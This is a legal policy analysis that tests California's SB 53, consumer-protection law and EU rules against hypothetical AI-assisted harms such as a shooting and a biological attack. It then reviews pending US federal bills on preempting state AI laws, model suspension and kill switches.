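Suppose a man asks a frontier chatbot which gun to buy and when a building is busiest, then shoots 12 people there. SB 53 wouldn't cover the shooting because the number of victims is below its casualty floor. It wouldn't cover a shooting with 60 victims either, because a gun is not a CBRN weapon and the murder clause doesn't apply when a person does the shooting. The public-information exclusion would probably apply too, since gun reviews and opening hours are easy to find online.

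The victims would be in the same position as the woman who sued OpenAI over her stalker. They would have to rely on negligence or product liability, and the gunman's own crime would make those claims harder to win. The developer's records could help them by showing what the gunman asked and whether he gave any warning of his plans.

A state has an easier route because it can sue the company over its public claims about its safeguards and cite the shooting as evidence that those claims were false, much as Florida has done. Such a suit could lead to penalties and product changes, but it wouldn't necessarily compensate the victims.

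### Misstated weapons safeguards

The two kinds of rule overlap most clearly when a company lies about its safeguards. Suppose a large developer announces that outside experts tried and failed to get help with nerve agents from its model, when no such test took place. The announcement breaks SB 53's ban on materially false statements about catastrophic risk, and the good-faith exception would not protect a company that invented a test.

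A misleading claim about how a chatbot responds to questions about nerve agents may also break the laws on unfair or deceptive practices. The difficulty is showing that the claim mattered to a consumer's decision. Someone who wants help with essays may not care about it, though a school or hospital choosing a supplier might.

Consumer law could also cost the company more, because a court may count each misled customer as a separate violation. At Florida's maximum of $10,000 per violation, penalties for 100 customers would match SB 53's maximum penalty for one false statement.

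Each law also covers some false statements that the other does not. A developer that sent the Office of Emergency Services a false risk summary in confidence could violate SB 53, even though no consumer would see the summary. If the developer lied to parents about its safeguards against self-harm, consumer law would apply but SB 53 would not. A company whose models are all below the compute threshold can't break SB 53, even by lying about weapons, but consumer law still applies to it in full.

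### A biological attack

Suppose a frontier model helps a man grow a pathogen by explaining why his experiments keep failing. He releases it in a railway station and kills 80 people. This fits SB 53's definition of a catastrophe, because the model gave expert-level help with a biological weapon and a single release killed more than 50 people. The help was also probably too specific to his own mistakes to count as public information.

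The single-incident rule would be harder to apply if he posted the pathogen to 20 offices over two months and killed four people at each. The developer could describe these as 20 separate incidents, each far below the floor. But the statute refers to a single incident "involving a frontier model" that does one of the listed things, and this wording also allows the state to argue that the incident was the model's assistance and that all 80 deaths arose from it.

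Even when an attack meets the definition, SB 53 doesn't make the developer liable for the deaths. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation points out that a developer could find a substantial catastrophic risk in a model already in use and have no duty under SB 53 to reduce it, unless its own framework promised that it would. At $10 million per life, the 80 deaths amount to $800 million in harm, but a developer that complied with SB 53 would owe the state nothing.

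The families could sue for negligence or a defective product, but like the shooting victims, they would face a dispute over the criminal's role. A large developer could at least pay the $800 million.

In the last case, the man downloads a small open-weight model and runs it on his own computer. It gives him the same help, and he kills the same number of people. The model took 3.3 × 10^24 operations to train, a thirtieth of the threshold, so SB 53 does not apply. This is the clearest gap in the frontier laws, because the danger is the same and only the training compute differs.

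California's legislature left smaller models to possible future laws. For now, SB 53 only encourages frontier developers to report serious incidents involving their smaller models, and this provision doesn't cover companies that make only small models. Phillips-Robins and Singer (2025) report in *The State of State AI Law* that critics of SB 1047 had already warned about this gap.

Consumer-harm law does little to fill the gap. The developer may have given the model away without promising that it was safe, so it may not have misled any consumer. The developer also has no record of the conversations, because they took place on the attacker's computer. Unless the police recover that computer, the victims' families may never learn which model the attacker used. Even if they do, the developer may be a university laboratory with little money or a foreign company with no assets in the United States.

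### The same cases under European law

European law makes the greatest difference when a frontier chatbot contributes to a small number of deaths. Its definition of systemic risk sets no minimum number of deaths, and a company that signed the Code of Practice must report even one to the regulator within ten days. Such a company would therefore have to report the self-harm case and probably the shooting, though it could dispute whether its answers contributed to the shooting. Reporting doesn't compensate a family, which would have to rely on product-liability law, including the new directive for products sold after 9 December 2026.

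The small companion app would normally remain outside the systemic-risk rules, because the Commission is unlikely to designate the model behind an obscure app. The new liability rules would still apply to the app.

In the biological case, the developer would have had to assess and reduce the risk before the attack, which SB 53 does not require. The European definition also has no separate exclusion for published information. But it covers only risks specific to a model's high-impact capabilities, so a company could still argue that repeating a textbook creates no systemic risk.

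European law only partly closes the gap for the small open-weight model. The Commission could designate it despite its low training compute, but someone would first have to discover what it could do, and by then people might already have downloaded it.

### Present harm and catastrophic risk

Critics say that frontier rules neglect people whom AI is already hurting. Cohere has warned that compute thresholds may distract regulators from harm caused by smaller models, and Perault and Ramaswamy fear that paperwork about catastrophes draws developers away from routine safety. The six cases give this complaint some support, because SB 53 offers almost nothing in the self-harm and shooting cases, which most resemble real lawsuits.

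Supporters can reply that SB 53 takes nothing away from these victims, because it adds to existing law and its heaviest duties apply to a handful of companies. California's governor also signed SB 243, the law on companion chatbots, within weeks of signing SB 53, so a legislature can deal with both problems.

Catastrophic risk and consumer harm compete for lawmakers' time, and lawmakers sometimes put consumer harm first. Stan (2026) reports in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that Senator Ted Cruz, who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, cancelled a committee session on AI legislation before the August 2026 recess to focus on child safety.

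The attention each kind of harm deserves depends partly on how many deaths it can be expected to cause. In the 2025 survey of biosecurity experts, the median participant thought that AI able to help half of non-experts make influenza virus would raise the yearly chance of a major epidemic from 0.3% to 1.25%. The survey defined a major epidemic as one that kills at least 100,000 people, so the increase means at least 950 more expected deaths a year, nearly all of them in the rare years when an epidemic happens. That is far more deaths than the current lawsuits against OpenAI involve. But the forecast assumes an ability that no trial has found in a model, and individual forecasters disagreed enormously about the risk. The lawsuits also leave out deaths over which nobody sued. The estimate is a reason not to ignore catastrophic risk, but it is too uncertain to show how lawmakers should divide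 their time between the two kinds of harm.

Consumer law sometimes works early, and its defenders can point to this when critics make the opposite complaint, that it can't prevent a catastrophe. A state can sue over a misleading claim before anyone is injured, and California sued OpenAI partly over models the company was still testing. A judge can also order a company to change its practices before the next incident.

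Consumer law only partly covers weapons risk, because a suit needs a public claim or an incident that has come to light. A developer that says nothing about its weapons safeguards deceives nobody, however dangerous its model is. Consumer law can punish a company for lying about its tests, but it gives a company that makes no claims little reason to run tests.

Campaigners for the two causes have begun to work together. In September 2026 they sent Senate leaders a joint letter, published by ARI (2026). The signatories include the Future of Life Institute and the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which focus on extreme risks, as well as Consumer Reports, Common Sense Media and Public Citizen. They asked for binding safety standards written by the government, mandatory independent audits, and freedom for states to go beyond federal rules. The consumer groups accepted a list that put catastrophic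 risk first. The signatories said extra safety rules for children's use of chatbots deserved attention, but did not include them in their minimum demands.

### Federal plans to override state law

The letter asks Congress to set a *floor*, meaning minimum rules that states can exceed. Many AI companies and Republican leaders prefer a *ceiling*, which stops states from adding rules. A valid federal law can preempt state law either because Congress explicitly says so or because a court finds that the two conflict.

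SB 53 allows California's Office of Emergency Services to let developers comply by following a federal incident-reporting rule, if that rule is at least as strict as the state's. Companies would then avoid duplicate reports, and California would keep its law.

Congress has so far refused to broadly limit state regulation of AI. Phillips-Robins and Singer report that in the summer of 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 against a proposed moratorium on such regulation. In December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order that told the attorney general to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. It also told his advisers to draft a federal law that would override state AI laws, except those on child safety and on states' own use of AI.

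The order does not cancel any state law by itself. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a campaign group, argues that no president or agency can do so, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). EPIC is right that a president acting alone cannot, but a federal agency can sometimes override state law, only with power granted by Congress.

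The White House set out its position more fully in a March 2026 framework. Biometric Update's *Senate Republicans press national AI framework to preempt states* reports that the framework would stop states from regulating AI development, on the ground that it is "an inherently interstate phenomenon", and would override state AI laws that impose "undue burdens". States could still enforce general laws that protect children and consumers and prevent fraud, and would keep control over zoning and their own use of AI.

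This closely follows the division between the two kinds of rule. SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 regulate development, so all three would probably no longer apply. Families could still sue for negligence, and attorneys general for deception. SB 243 is harder to classify because it protects children and consumers but is not a general law, since it applies only to companion chatbots.

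The table compares the federal proposals. None of the bills had become law by early December 2026.

| Proposal | State laws it would override | State laws it would leave |
|---|---|---|
| Executive order, December 2025 | None directly; it seeks court rulings and a new federal law | In the proposed law: child safety and states' own use of AI |
| White House framework, March 2026 | Rules on AI development and "unduly" burdensome AI laws | General laws on children, fraud and consumers; zoning; states' own use of AI |
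| FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) | Disclosure, audit and incident-reporting rules for developers, including most of SB 53, RAISE and SB 315 | General laws; rules for companies and people who use AI; protection of minors; states' own use of AI |
| Senate draft by Thune, Cruz and Klobuchar | State AI laws, in wording not yet public | Not yet known |
| Hawley and Blumenthal's bill (S. 2938) | No explicit override reported | Probably all laws that don't conflict with it |
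| Lieu and Moran's shutdown bill | No explicit override reported | Probably all laws that don't conflict with it |
| Anthropic's draft | Some state laws, in wording the company has promised to revise | Unclear until the revision |

### The FRONTIER Act

The FRONTIER Act is the most detailed of these proposals. It grew out of a June 2026 draft by Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat. The draft would have preempted state laws for three years (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). DLA Piper expected the draft to leave companion chatbot laws alone but thought it might override all three state frontier laws.

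Obernolte introduced the FRONTIER Act on 23 July, and LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) lists three Republican and three Democratic sponsors. The House referred the bill to two committees. On 19 November Trahan released a summary of an updated version and promised the full text later, according to Targeted News Service. The details here come from the July text and may change.

The override in the July text has no time limit, but it covers only certain subjects. Under the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), states could not impose "new substantive obligations" on AI developers concerning outside audits, incident reporting or disclosure about catastrophic risk. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Trahan's office names SB 53, RAISE and SB 315 as the intended targets, though a state might argue that its existing law is not "new". SB 53's whistleblower protections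 are not among the listed subjects, so they would probably remain in force.

California would lose most of its frontier law but gain stronger federal rules. A developer would have to report stolen weights or loss of control even if no one was injured, so an event like the attack on Hugging Face would fit the reporting rule much better. Developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years would need a government-licensed independent organisation to judge whether their safeguards were adequate. Penalties could reach $1 million per violation per day. State attorneys general who joined the scheme could help enforce it.

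The Secretary of Commerce could also suspend a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order would last up to 45 days, and a final order would last 90 days. The final order could be renewed, and the developer could challenge it in court. In the frontier biological case, officials could suspend the model before the attack if they learned of the danger in time. California doesn't have that power under SB 53.

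The Act would make this procedure the federal government's only way to restrict a frontier model because of imminent catastrophic risk. That would limit improvised measures like the June 2026 export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5. According to Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026), those controls applied only to foreigners, but Anthropic had to suspend access for everyone because it couldn't check users' nationality in real time. The government lifted the controls later that month.

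The bill would do much less about the small open-weight model. It uses the same threshold as SB 53, 10^26 operations, and officials could raise it but not lower it. ARI argues that a federal agency needs the power to adjust which models a law covers, because Congress is slow to update statutes. Under this bill, officials could drop harmless models as training compute grows, but they could not add a dangerous small one.

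States might not be able to fill the gap. The bill's override on incident reporting covers AI models of any size, so California could not require the small model's developer to report that someone had misused it. The override on disclosure and audits is less clear because it depends on the term "catastrophic risk", which the bill defines by reference to frontier models. A state could therefore argue that its disclosure and audit rules for smaller models are still valid.

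The list of subjects covers disclosure, audits and reporting, but not a simple duty to take reasonable care. Under the July wording, a state might therefore lose the power to make a developer publish its safety plan but keep the power to require safeguards, as the vetoed SB 1047 would have done. A court might still find that such a duty conflicts with the federal scheme.

Consumer-harm law would remain almost intact. Families and attorneys general could still bring the same claims in the self-harm and shooting cases. A developer that lied about its weapons safeguards would probably escape SB 53's ban on false statements, but not general deception law. The main doubt is about which remedies courts could order. Texas wants a court-appointed expert to approve OpenAI's new models. If the expert examines catastrophic risk, OpenAI could argue that the state court's order amounts to a forbidden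 audit.

### The Senate talks and the other bills

The Senate draft may be stricter than the FRONTIER Act. John Thune, the Republican majority leader, is negotiating it with Cruz and with Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat. As Stan describes it, companies with the most advanced models would have a *duty of care*, meaning they would have to design their products to prevent catastrophic risks. The government could block the release of a model it judged unsafe, and the company could challenge the decision in federal court. Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026) adds that the commerce secretary might be able to demand proof that developers are taking reasonable steps.

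A duty of care would fill the gap that ARI identified in SB 53 by requiring a developer that finds a serious danger to act on it. The draft would also override state AI laws, but the senators have not published the text, so nobody outside the talks can tell whether that means only the frontier laws or also laws like SB 243. If it includes SB 243, families could lose a state duty to protect suicidal teenagers that a federal duty to prevent catastrophes would not replace.

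Republican Josh Hawley and Democrat Richard Blumenthal want a federal programme to assess and monitor AI systems. They told congressional leaders that "industry-led evaluations are not enough" (Solender, 2026, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*). Solender mentions no override of state law in their bill. Without an explicit override, SB 53 and the consumer statutes would stay in force except where a court found a conflict.

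Anthropic's leaked draft would give the government less power to act alone than the FRONTIER Act would. TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026) reports that independent evaluators would tell the Commerce Department within 72 hours if they found a catastrophic risk. The department would then have to persuade a federal judge to stop the release. Under the FRONTIER Act, the secretary could act first and defend the decision afterwards. Going to a judge first protects a company from a hasty or political order, but it could delay action by days if a model were already public.

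Anthropic's draft also copies SB 53's scale of harm, with a floor of about 50 deaths or serious injuries or $1 billion in damage. Any numerical floor produces some absurd results, and TechSpot mocks this one because a model could apparently cause 49 deaths and $999 million in damage without qualifying. The more serious objection is that states could lose the power to deal with harm below the floor if a federal law combines a high floor with a broad override of state laws. According to The Next Web, the draft would override some state laws, but Anthropic admitted that the wording was "not precise enough" and said it would rewrite it.

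Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, have proposed a narrower bill. It would require the most powerful models to have a "kill switch" and let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to shut a model down in certain emergencies, such as a loss of control. According to Roll Call, the maximum penalties would be $2 million a day for lacking the switch and $20 million a day for defying an order. Its report doesn't mention any override of state law.

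The federal cybersecurity agency would decide which models the shutdown bill covers, so it might include a small model with a dangerous ability. But a shutdown order would do little to stop an attacker from using an open-weight model they had already downloaded.

Everett and Gold (2026) reported in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* that Senate negotiators had reached a standstill by late September. Cruz said any committee vote would have to wait for the "lame duck" session between the November election and the start of the new Congress. All pending bills lapse when that Congress takes over in January 2027, and their sponsors would have to reintroduce them.
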